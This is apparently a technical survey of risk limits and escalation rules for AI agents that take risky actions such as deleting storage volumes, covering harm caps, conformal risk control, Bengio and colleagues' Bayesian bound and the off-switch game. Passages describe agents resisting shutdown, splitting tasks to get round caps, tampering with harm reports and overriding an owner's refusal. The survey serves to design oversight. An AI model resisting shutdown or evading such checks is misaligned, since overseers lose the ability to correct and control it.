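In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that proposed biological sequences for testing, some of which were infeasible. A moderate limit on infeasible proposals led to better sequences because the program wasted fewer tests. A correct expected-utility calculation would have avoided this waste without a limit, so the limit helped because the program's own estimates contained errors.

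A cap gives much less protection against a wrong probability, since it relies on the same p as the rest of the layer.

### Prohibitions, penalties and caps

With the owner available, a 0.1% cap has the same effect as raising the loss from 490 to 2,000, since 1 − 2/2,000 = 0.999. Their effects differ when another value in the table changes.

| Situation | Delete above, with a loss of 2,000 | Delete above, with a 0.1% cap |
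|---|---|---|
| Asking costs 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Asking costs 8 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Nobody to ask, saving of 10 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Nobody to ask, saving of 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.999 |

With a penalty for harm, the layer will still risk the harm if the benefit is large enough. That is right if the operator would accept a one-in-three chance of losing 2,000 to save 1,000. An operator who would not accept it should cap the probability of harm instead. Prinster and colleagues also argue that people know what level of risk they want, but most algorithms require a penalty weight. Finding the weight that produces the desired risk takes trial and error, which in a risky setting causes the harm the operator wanted to avoid.

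A prohibition rules out a type of action, such as erasing an audit log, whatever the estimated probability of harm. Capping that probability at zero is a poor substitute, because the layer can never be completely certain that a volume is unused and would have to refuse every deletion. Prohibitions work best when the harm is severe and the layer's estimate of its probability is unreliable. But the layer has to recognise the prohibited action, and a rule against erasing the log may miss a command that deletes the folder containing it.

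In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes applying limits on harm first and comparing expected utility only among the options that pass. Duffey treats the limits as institutional decisions that someone must take responsibility for, and warns that a small change in a limit can abruptly change which options remain. At p = 0.998, for example, raising the cap from 0.19% to 0.21% changes the agent's choice from asking the owner to deleting.

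### From a tolerated number of harms to a cap

A figure such as 0.1% sounds strict, but an agent may act thousands of times. If each of n independent actions has a risk of ε, then

P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 deletions at 0.1% each, the chance of destroying at least one volume by mistake is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and the expected number of destroyed volumes is one. An operator should therefore decide how much risk is acceptable across all the deletions, then work out the cap for each one. If the company will accept a 5% chance of losing any volume during 1,000 deletions, the cap has to be about 0.005% per deletion, or one in 19,500. To be 95% confident of meeting that cap from past records alone, the designer would need about 58,000 similar deletions with no mistakes. Few companies have such records, so an operator with this tolerance should usually keep backups or a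 waiting period rather than rely on the estimated probability of harm.

The calculation assumes that every deletion carries the maximum risk. If the average risk of the deletions that pass is 0.02%, the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 is only 18%. A running budget uses the estimated risk of each deletion instead. The operator sets a total for the month, say 0.05, and the layer subtracts each estimate until nothing is left. That allows 50 deletions at 0.1% or 500 at 0.01%. The sum of the risks is an upper limit on the probability of any harm, even when the actions are not independent.

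A budget also prevents an agent from getting round a cap by splitting its work. Ten deletions that each have a 0.09% chance of causing harm all pass a 0.1% cap, although together they carry a risk of nearly 0.9%. For the same reason, a cap should apply to the whole task if the agent chooses how to divide it.

Risks that share a cause can produce many losses at once. Suppose all 1,000 deletions rely on one inventory, and there is a 0.1% chance that the inventory is wrong about every volume. The expected number of losses is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance of losing nothing and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. The cap and the budget treat this case the same as 1,000 separate risks. Limiting how many volumes the agent may delete before someone checks the results would reduce the loss if the inventory is wrong.

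### The average risk or an upper bound

Suppose one of 500 similar deletions destroyed a volume in use. If the designer starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior for the failure rate is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 500. Its mean is 2/502, or 0.40%. The layer may act when the probability of failure is below one in 245, or 0.41%, so it deletes the volume. But there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the 95% upper *credible bound*, which is about 0.94%. If the layer compared this bound, instead of the mean, with the 0.41% limit, it would ask the owner.

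For a single deletion, expected utility depends only on the mean, so using the bound gives up a gain of 0.05. The argument for the bound is stronger when the layer applies one estimate to many volumes. If the true rate is 0.94%, the expected utility of each deletion is about 2.6 lower than that of asking, and the loss repeats until someone notices. Each time the layer asks, it also gets a labelled case that improves the estimate for later volumes, a benefit the simple calculation leaves out.

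The choice of prior also affects the mean. Under a uniform prior the mean is about 0.4%, twice the observed frequency of one in 500, or 0.2%. With so few failures, the layer's decision may depend more on the designer's choice of prior than on the record. A wide gap between the mean and the bound is a sign of this.

A credible bound describes a class of cases, so it fails for the volume at hand if that volume differs from the 500 in some way that matters, such as belonging to a production account when the others were test volumes. A low bound can also require a lot of data. To get it below 0.1%, the designer needs about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

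### Limits on the worst outcomes

A cap on probability doesn't account for how bad the harm is. An operator can also set a limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 0.1%.

Suppose two volumes each have p = 0.998. If the first is in use, deleting it loses exactly 490. If the second is in use, deleting it loses 100 with a probability of 90% and 4,000 with a probability of 10%, which also averages 490. The two deletions have the same expected utility and probability of harm. For the first, the worst 0.1% of outcomes all lose 490, so the CVaR is 490. For the second, the worst 0.1% consists of a 0.02% chance of losing 4,000 and a 0.08% chance of losing 100, so the CVaR is (0.02 × 4,000 + 0.08 × 100) / 0.1 = 880. A CVaR limit of 500 would allow the first deletion and forbid the second.

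Duffey estimates both the probability of harm and the CVaR by simulation. In the worked example, a policy acts for 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that the environment turns bad permanently. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the aggressive policy loses a further 10 when the bad period begins. Harm means a total of −40 or lower. The aggressive policy reaches that total if the bad period begins within the first four steps, and the cautious one only if it begins at the first step.

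| Policy | Expected utility | Probability of harm | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Cautious | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

Any cap between 2.0% and 7.8% excludes the aggressive policy. The cautious policy also has the higher expected utility, so maximizing expected utility without a cap would lead to the same choice. The example shows how to calculate the measures, but it isn't evidence that caps improve decisions.

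CVaR estimates rely on rare events. With 10,000 simulated runs, the worst 0.1% is only ten runs. Duffey used 200,000 runs, and recommends simulating dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for the difference. Adding runs doesn't help if the simulation leaves out the monthly job that uses the volume.

### Bengio and colleagues' bound

The layer may also be unsure which theory of the world is right, and the theories may disagree sharply about the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Obeying the most alarmed member is safe, but it may block everything. Their compromise weights each member's alarm by how plausible that member's theory is.

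Suppose the layer has three hypotheses about volumes with quiet logs:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted risk of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet log means that nobody uses the volume | 0.970 | 0.1% | 0.00097 |
| Some of these volumes serve monthly jobs | 0.025 | 5% | 0.00125 |
| The logging service has been losing records | 0.005 | 20% | 0.00100 |

The products add up to the average risk, 0.32%, which would pass a cap of 0.5%. Bengio and colleagues' method works differently:

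1. Multiply each hypothesis's posterior by the harm it predicts for the proposed action.
2. Choose the hypothesis with the largest product, here the one about monthly jobs.
3. Compare the harm that this hypothesis predicts, 5%, with the cap, and reject the action if it is higher.

The layer therefore rejects the deletion. The third hypothesis predicts even more harm, but it is too implausible to be chosen.

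The proof uses the fact that the chosen hypothesis has a product of posterior and predicted probability of harm at least as large as that of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has the highest posterior, the chosen one must predict at least as much harm. The true risk is then no higher than the figure the layer compared with the cap.

For independent observations from one fixed process, Bengio and colleagues show that the true hypothesis eventually reaches the highest posterior and stays there. The set of hypotheses must be countable and include the true one with a prior above zero, and no two hypotheses may make identical predictions about the data. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations required, and the bound can fail before that number is reached. In the example, if the logging service has been losing records, the risk is 20%, four times the figure the layer used.

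An agent's observations are rarely independent, since its own actions affect what it sees next. The true hypothesis may then never become the most probable one. Still, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This gives a first upper bound on the true risk, which is the largest product divided by δ times the true hypothesis's prior. If that prior is 1% and δ is 5%, the layer divides 0.00125 by 0.0005 and gets 2.5, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1.

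The second bound is tighter. The layer ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk that any of the kept hypotheses predicts. If α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a strong guarantee for an agent that acts all day. With α = 0.01, the layer keeps the first two hypotheses and the bound is 5%, but the guarantee here requires α to be below 0.0005. At that level, the layer keeps all three hypotheses and the bound is 20%. The designer cannot check whether α is small enough without knowing the prior of the true hypothesis, and therefore which hypothesis is true.

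Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game of up to 25 turns. On each turn, an agent chose one of ten options, each described by ten random yes-or-no features. The reward was the number of the option's "yes" features that were on a hidden list, plus random noise. At the start, the agent treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The game "exploded" and ended if a reward exceeded a threshold, which was about the best option's average reward. High rewards were therefore also dangerous, as when a company's most profitable choice is harmful.

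The experiment consisted of 10,000 games with each of several safety rules and several caps. One rule used the true risk, which an agent wouldn't normally know, another used the posterior average, and the others used the two bounds. The rule that used the true risk almost eliminated explosions at low caps, but explosions were common with a cap of 10% per turn. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The rule that used the posterior average prevented all explosions at low caps but allowed many at higher ones.

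The second bound's results depended heavily on α. Values near 0 blocked almost every option, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little, while values near 1 blocked almost nothing. In between, the bound performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. A 95% guarantee in this game would require an α below about 0.00005, where the agent can do very little. The rule for independent data was similarly restrictive, although the game does not satisfy its assumptions.

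When α was large, the bound also usually underestimated the risk of options whose true risk was 50%. Across all options, it overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires, but that good overall result came from the safer options. A designer who tests a bound should therefore check the dangerous cases separately.

The layer also learns about harm only from records. If every failure gets reported, the hypotheses "harm occurs when a service fails" and "harm occurs when somebody reports a failure" fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues note that a small α keeps both hypotheses in the set, so the layer could reject a first attempt to tamper with the reports if the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm. They list several problems to solve before such a bound can be used in practice, including how to compute the posteriors and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes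 in the risk estimate.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with any score, calibrated or not, and uses past cases to choose how cautious the system should be. Unlike the methods so far, conformal risk control doesn't need a prior, a list of hypotheses or a trustworthy p.

In the storage case, the designer takes n past requests with known outcomes and works out, for each possible threshold on p, how many volumes in use the layer would have deleted. The designer then picks the lowest threshold for which

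(wrong deletions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 treats the next case as if it will go wrong. If no threshold passes, the layer uses the most cautious setting, which here means deleting nothing without asking. With a limit of 0.1%, the company's 1,000 records are just enough, because 1/1,001 is slightly below 0.1%. The threshold must still be high enough to exclude all 100 volumes in use. With fewer than 999 records, no threshold passes. The method also works for amounts of harm if the designer adds up the losses and replaces the added 1 with the largest possible loss.

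The guarantee is that the expected harm on the next case is no higher than the limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is an average over both the next case and the past cases that the designer happened to collect. An unlucky set of past cases can produce a threshold that is too low. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a program marked growths in medical images and was allowed to miss 10% of their area. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it missed more than 10% in many of them.

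The conformal formula is also close to the posterior mean under a uniform prior. For one failure in 500, the formula gives 2/501 and the posterior mean is 2/502, so a layer with a limit of 0.41% would pass both tests but fail the test based on the 95% bound. The conformal method controls the average, so it is less cautious than its name may suggest.

A limit on the average rate of wrong deletions can allow higher rates among some requests. The average covers all requests, including those that the layer passes to the owner, so if the layer deletes only a tenth of the volumes, a 0.1% limit allows 1% of the deletions to be wrong. The rate can also vary between groups of requests. If 5% of requests concern production volumes and the layer wrongly deletes 1.5% of those, but only 0.02% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.094%, which is within the limit. The designer can calibrate the groups separately,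 but each would then need its own 999 records to support a 0.1% limit.

The guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so changes in the data after deployment can break it. Greater caution must also never increase the harm. This holds if the layer's only alternative to deleting is asking, but it can fail if the layer instead disconnects doubtful volumes for a trial week. Raising the threshold for deletion then leads to more disconnections, and the harm from interruptions could outweigh the harm avoided by deleting less. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases the harm can exceed the limit by almost any amount. Assigning each threshold the worst harm found at that threshold or any stricter one restores the guarantee, but may be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the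 essential requirement is stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case should hardly affect the result. Ensuring that harm never increases with caution is one way to meet this requirement.

Prinster and colleagues extend the method from thresholds to whole agents. Suppose an old agent is known to be safe and a new one looks better but is untested. Their method limits the ratio of the new agent's probability of taking any given action to the old agent's, and enforces the limit by discarding some of the new agent's proposals. It uses the old agent's records to set the limit, giving more weight to actions that the new agent would take more often. The operator only has to state the tolerated risk. The environment must respond to each action as it did before, and the old records must cover the actions in question. An old agent that never deleted anything without asking provides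 no evidence about unreviewed deletions, so the method would not permit any.

### Acting only when a local lower bound is high enough

An overall average can hide a weak spot, so it is natural to estimate reliability from the cases most like the current one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, do this for a group of language models that debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round the system does the following:

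1. It summarises the debate by two numbers, the average probability the models give to the leading answer and its margin over the second.
2. It finds the 128, 256 or 512 past debates with the closest numbers and calculates the share in which the leading answer was correct.
3. It subtracts an allowance for differences between those debates and the current one, and another for chance variation in the sample.
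4. It takes the highest of the three results as a lower bound on the probability of being correct. If this clears a threshold, the system answers. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the last round the question goes to a person.

The operator sets a budget, which is the highest acceptable probability that the system answers and is wrong. Wang and colleagues reserve 3 percentage points of it for failures of the statistical bound and 2 for information lost in the two-number summary. A budget of 33% therefore leaves 28%, so the system may answer when the lower bound on its probability of being correct is at least 72%.

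They tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, on six sets of questions:

| Questions | Wrong after the last round | Budget | Answered | Correct when answered | Answered and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 94% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 89% | 3.2% |
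| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53% | 83% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9% | 70% | 2.7% |

The system used only 9–12% of its budget on the first four sets, but this is weak evidence of safety because every budget was larger than the error rate after the last round. A system that answered every question would also have stayed within budget. Wang and colleagues chose the budgets on training data so that the system would use about a tenth of them. They describe the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as a sign of insufficient data, not as settings for real use.

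A simple confidence threshold, tuned to answer the same share of questions, was about as accurate, with differences of at most 1.6 percentage points on the first four sets. The advantage Wang and colleagues claim is that an operator can state a budget in advance and get a rule whose assumptions can be inspected. They do not claim to beat confidence thresholds.

For the storage volume, the method requires far too many past cases. With the paper's settings and 512 past cases, the allowance for chance variation is nearly 8 percentage points, so even a perfect record supports a lower bound of only about 92%. Reaching 99.6% would take about 180,000 similar cases, all correct. Much of this requirement comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that doesn't take into account that errors are rare. An exact calculation for a perfect record would need about 1,500 cases, before any allowance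 for differences between them.

The bound is local, but the final guarantee is an average over all questions. It also assumes that the allowance for differences between debates is large enough and that the summary leaves out little of importance, and the data cannot confirm either assumption. Wang and colleagues prove that if either assumption can fail, the probability of failure is added to the budget.

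### Choosing a guarantee

The methods offer different guarantees, and some need far more data than others. In the table, a clean case is a past case with no harmful deletion.

| Method | What the limit applies to | Clean cases needed for a 0.1% limit | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the estimated risk | Each case, if p is right | None | A miscalibrated p |
| 95% credible bound | The average risk in a class of similar cases | About 3,000 | A poor prior, or a case unlike the others |
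| Limit on CVaR | The worst share of the modelled outcomes | Depends on the model | Dangers missing from the model |
| Bengio and colleagues, independent data | Each action, after an unknown number of observations | Not known | Dependent data, or no true hypothesis in the set |
| Bengio and colleagues, dependent data | Every action at all times, with probability 1 − δ | Not known | An α that is too large, or no true hypothesis in the set |
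| Conformal risk control | The average over requests and sets of records | 999 | New kinds of case, or harm that rises with caution |
| Wang and colleagues | The average over all cases | Impossible with their settings, which need a budget above 5% | Poor matches between cases, or a poor summary |

For most storage agents, a credible bound for each class of action is the easiest method to explain and check. Conformal risk control is useful when the layer's scores are hard to interpret but good records exist. An operator can combine either method with a monthly budget to limit the risk that builds up over many actions, which a limit on single actions doesn't cover.

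Whatever the method, the layer needs a rule for cases where every option exceeds the cap. Suppose a disk is about to fill up and stop a service, and the agent could free space by deleting a volume that may still be needed, but its owner cannot be reached. Doing nothing might carry a 10% risk of harm and deleting the volume 2%. A cap below 2% that counts only harm from acting would block the deletion and leave the larger risk in place. The designer should count harm from inaction as well, and specify in advance whether the layer then takes the least risky option or alerts someone with the authority to exceed the cap.

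## Escalating to a reviewer who is costly and sometimes wrong

So far the owner of the volume has always ruled correctly. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves, for a simple game between a robot and a human, that under this assumption an agent that cares only about expected utility has a good reason to let someone else decide. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows U, the action's utility to them. The robot's goal is to maximise U, but it has only a probability distribution over U. Switching off is worth 0.

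Acting is therefore worth E[U], the average of U. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it otherwise, so the outcome is worth max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a harmful outcome. The proof works like the one for the value of information, because the human's ruling is a check that always reveals whether U is positive.

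In the storage case, the gain from deferring is the smaller of 10p and 490(1 − p). It is 9.5 at p = 0.95 and 0.98 at p = 0.998. The game subtracts nothing for the human's time. If we subtract 2 for asking, deferring is still worthwhile at p = 0.95 but not at p = 0.998.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The proof needs a human whose ruling depends on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth only a fraction of E[U], which can't beat the better of acting and switching off. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs more often when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then

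σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the probability of approval rises with U. A correction is a ruling against what the robot would have done on its own. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human's rulings follow U closely. When the robot is fairly sure and the human is unreliable, the robot does better by deciding alone. In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the paper found that this lowers the value of the robot's work, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

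Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumption of a normal distribution and gave the human separate error rates for good and harmful actions. This version suits a decision layer, because a designer can estimate both rates from records. Suppose the owner approves 5% of harmful deletions and refuses 10% of harmless ones. Asking is then worth

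0.90 × 10p − 0.05 × 490(1 − p) − 2 = 33.5p − 26.5

| Owner | Abstain below | Delete without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.20 | 0.9959 |
| Approves 5% of harmful deletions | 0.77 | 0.9957 |
| Refuses 10% of harmless deletions | 0.22 | 0.9939 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 0.79 | 0.9936 |

Wrong approvals account for most of the rise in the lower threshold. Each volume in use that reaches the owner now carries an expected loss of 24.5 (5% of 490), and many volumes are in use when p is low. At p = 0.5, asking this owner is worth −9.75, compared with 3 for a perfect owner. A layer that kept the old threshold of 0.20 would send the owner many volumes that it should leave alone.

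The upper threshold falls from 0.996 to 0.994, mainly because the reviewer sometimes refuses wrongly. Near that threshold almost every volume is unused, so a 10% chance of losing the saving of 10 lowers the expected utility of asking by about 1. The layer therefore acts without asking once the risk that a volume is in use falls below about one in 155, rather than one in 245.

With g, L and c as before, and with f for the share of harmful actions the reviewer approves and r for the share of harmless ones the reviewer refuses, the layer should abstain below

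(c + fL) / ((1 − r)g + fL)

and act without asking above

((1 − f)L − c) / ((1 − f)L + rg)

as long as the first value is lower than the second. With the owner's 10% rate of wrong refusals, the two meet when f reaches about 70%, and from there on asking is never the best option.

Because the owner can err, the operator also has to decide whether the harm cap covers harm that a reviewer has approved. At p = 0.95, the chance that the volume is in use and the owner approves its deletion anyway is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If a 0.1% cap covers such harm, the layer may escalate only when p is at least 0.98.

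### When the agent's own model is wrong

The proof also assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. A layer that wrongly assigns p = 1 calculates that asking gains nothing, so it will not ask if asking has even a small downside.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between an action worth 1 and another that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function turns the −50 into +54, and a faulty robot takes the second action whatever the human says. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the robot can gain from a game. A shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot weighs it like any other advice. If the program forces the robot to obey, the human can secure an average of 0.9, but only if the robot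 can't avoid situations in which the human can give the instruction. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified module that can stop the system even when the rest of the program contains serious errors.

The off-switch game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether CIRL's treatment of a shutdown as evidence about human preferences is a strength or a flaw. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) reply to Carey that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. They also show that corrigibility in CIRL depends on other assumptions, such as the game having only one round. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that proposes an action and is told to shut down may stay on, because it could propose a better action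 in the next round. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem. In their examples, robots that disobeyed usually paused or gathered more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had rejected.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes another objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent could resist shutdown, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act on its conclusion without ever needing to defer. If its method of learning leads to the wrong conclusion, its initial uncertainty won't have protected anyone. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game paper, replied that the agent would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original proof. He also argued that having a machine learn human values is much easier than writing them all down. The two disagree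 mainly about what happens when the learning method is slightly wrong.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the robot learns about the human's utility. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot estimates the human's utility from them and then acts, does nothing or defers. If the human sometimes chooses wrongly, a robot with no uncertainty never defers. If sending messages also reduces utility, it doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational human. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only the single best-fitting utility function never deferred. Three versions that kept a distribution over utility functions did defer, and they made similar decisions. By the same reasoning, a decision layer that replaces its posterior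 with the single most likely state gains nothing from consulting a reviewer.

Suppose a company rule sends every production volume to the owner, p is 0.998, and the owner refuses the deletion. With the error rates above, a refusal is 9.5 times as likely for a volume in use as for an unused one. It lowers the odds from 499 to 1 to about 53 to 1, so p is still 0.981 and deletion has an expected utility of 0.66. A layer that treated the refusal only as evidence would therefore delete the volume against the owner's decision. To prevent this, a refusal should remove the deletion from the permitted actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a related point about agents that can shut down or tamper with their own reward. It shows that maximising a single reward cannot meet five standard conditions for accepting correction in all such settings, and proposes separate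 objectives in a fixed order, with safety ahead of the task.

### Learning where the reviewer is better

Under Chow's rule, the agent escalates when it is likely to be wrong. *Learning to defer* also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be wrong in the same case, and escalates only when the reviewer's advantage exceeds the utility lost by asking. The designer needs records of past cases that show what the agent knew, how the reviewer ruled and what turned out to be true. A model fitted to these records predicts f and r for each new case, and the layer uses them in the formula for asking.

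Suppose two volumes have p = 0.90. The owner of the first created it and makes mistakes at the rates above, so asking is worth 3.65. The owner of the second inherited it from a team that has left and approves half of the harmful deletions in such cases. Asking that owner is worth −18.4, so the layer should abstain. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat the two volumes alike.

A reviewer with a low overall error rate can still be unreliable in the same cases as the agent. Suppose a reviewer who relies on the same activity log approves the deletion of six of the 100 in-use volumes in the company's records, and all six are among the ten with quiet logs. The overall rate of wrong approvals is only 6%, but for volumes with quiet logs it is 60%. After a quiet log, p is 0.986. Deleting without asking is then worth 3.15, while asking this reviewer is worth 2.85 if the reviewer also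 refuses 10% of harmless deletions. The reviewer is most often wrong in the cases where deletion looks safest to the agent. A designer should therefore measure f on the kind of case that the layer would escalate. A second reviewer is most useful with access to different facts, such as the schedule of monthly jobs.

The records also have gaps. If the owner refuses a deletion, nobody may find out whether the volume was in use, and cases that the layer decided alone have no ruling from the owner. Investigating some of the refusals and sending the owner a small random sample of cases fills both gaps for a known amount of work.

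### A stronger model as the reviewer

A larger language model answers within seconds and doesn't get tired, which makes it an attractive first reviewer. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested this on agents that carry out household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. A smaller model proposes each action. If the probabilities it gave to the words of that action are too low on average, a larger model works out its own action from scratch, and the agent carries it out. These are the results for 400 tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the smaller model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one:

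| Who decides | Tasks completed | Cost of running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 68% | $9 |
| Larger model at randomly chosen steps | 77% | $14 |
| Larger model at uncertain steps | 81% | $16 |
| Larger model only | 78% | $45 |

The larger model decided only about 15% of the steps, and the combination did at least as well as the larger model alone for about a third of the cost. But random escalation produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The uncertainty signal added about four percentage points, not much more than the sampling error. On MiniGrid, a game about finding a key and opening a door, the combination completed 95% of tasks and GPT-5.2 alone completed 99%.

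Uncertainty about the action separated good steps from bad better than uncertainty about the reasoning before it. On 2,411 recorded steps, Piatrashyn and colleagues' three preferred measures had an AUROC of 0.68–0.71 for the action and 0.60–0.68 for the reasoning. GPT-5.2 labelled the steps and later served as the reviewer, so these figures partly measure agreement with the reviewer.

On ALFWorld, most escalations came late in the task, because the smaller model became less certain the longer it followed a bad course of action. This timing would be a problem for irreversible actions, since an agent with access to real storage might already have deleted something by then. Whenever the smaller model escalated, the larger one also had to choose an action and could not abstain or pass the case to a person.

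A designer can instead use the larger model's verdict as a check and leave the final ruling to the owner. Suppose consulting the model lowers utility by 0.2, and it approves 20% of harmful deletions and refuses 10% of harmless ones, whatever the log shows. After a quiet log, its approval raises p from 0.986 to 0.997, and the layer deletes. If it refuses, the layer asks the owner, who is again assumed never to be wrong. This plan is worth 8.10, compared with 7.86 for going straight to the owner, and the owner answers in only 11% of cases. If the model tends to miss the same harmful deletions as the agent, and approves 60% of them when the log is quiet, its approval raises p only to 0.991. The layer then asks the owner whatever the verdict, so consulting the model is a waste. Larger models do share failures with smaller ones, as Shaikh's programming test showed.

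### Limited capacity as a price

If the layer would send 60 questions a day to an owner who can answer only 20, the designer can raise the penalty for asking until the layer sends no more than 20. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold in a similar way, choosing the one that brought the average number of calls to the larger model closest to five per task.

Suppose the owner is never wrong but has a long queue, which raises the penalty for asking from 2 to 5. The layer now abstains up to p = 0.50 and deletes without asking above 1 − 5/490, or 0.990. It therefore accepts a risk of wrong deletion of up to one in 98, instead of one in 245. At p = 0.993, deletion is worth 6.5, while the value of asking has fallen from 7.93 to 4.93. The layer now deletes the volume without asking because the queue is longer, even though the evidence about the volume is the same.

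If the estimates are right, this is the correct use of a scarce reviewer. Before subtracting the cost of asking, a review gains the smaller of 10p and 490(1 − p). That is 4 for a volume with p = 0.40, 9.5 for one with p = 0.95 and 3.43 for one with p = 0.993. If the owner has time for only one question, it should be about the volume with p = 0.95. But a small error in p matters most near the upper threshold, where p is also hardest to verify, and when the queue is crowded, the person who might have noticed the error won't review those volumes.

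A harm cap prevents a full queue from causing risky unreviewed deletions. With a cap of 0.1%, the layer may not delete a volume with p = 0.993 without asking, however busy the owner is. It asks if the penalty for asking is below 9.93 and abstains if it is higher. A full queue then leaves some unused volumes in place, at a loss of 10 each. The cap also protects against an agent or user who floods the queue with trivial questions, which would otherwise raise the penalty and let risky deletions through. Limiting how many questions each user or agent may send would help keep the queue short.

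### Routine approval and alert fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without checking it, and *alert fatigue* is the loss of attention caused by too many warnings. An escalation system encourages both, because most of the actions it sends for review are harmless. If p is 0.95 for every volume in the queue, an owner who approves everything without looking is right 19 times out of 20, and may not hear about the mistake for months.

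Asking such an owner is equivalent to deleting the volume and losing 2 units of utility. At p = 0.95, asking has an expected utility of −17, while a layer that assumes a perfect owner would calculate 7.5. If the owner refuses 10% of harmless deletions, asking is better than abstaining at this p only if the owner also catches at least 73% of the harmful ones. The approval rate doesn't show whether the owner meets that threshold. The fairly careful owner from the earlier example would approve 86% of these requests, and most of the refusals would be mistakes.

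The owner's error rate may depend on the number of questions. Suppose the owner approves 5% of harmful deletions when there are 20 questions a day and 40% when there are 100. At the higher rate, asking is the best choice only for p between about 0.966 and 0.990, compared with 0.79 to 0.994 at the lower rate. If the original 20 questions concern volumes with p = 0.95, the owner's inattention lowers the value of each of those reviews by 8.6, or 171.5 in total. That is a loss of about 2.1 for each of the 80 additional questions, roughly as much as the time needed to answer it. A designer who counts only the answering time will therefore send too many questions.

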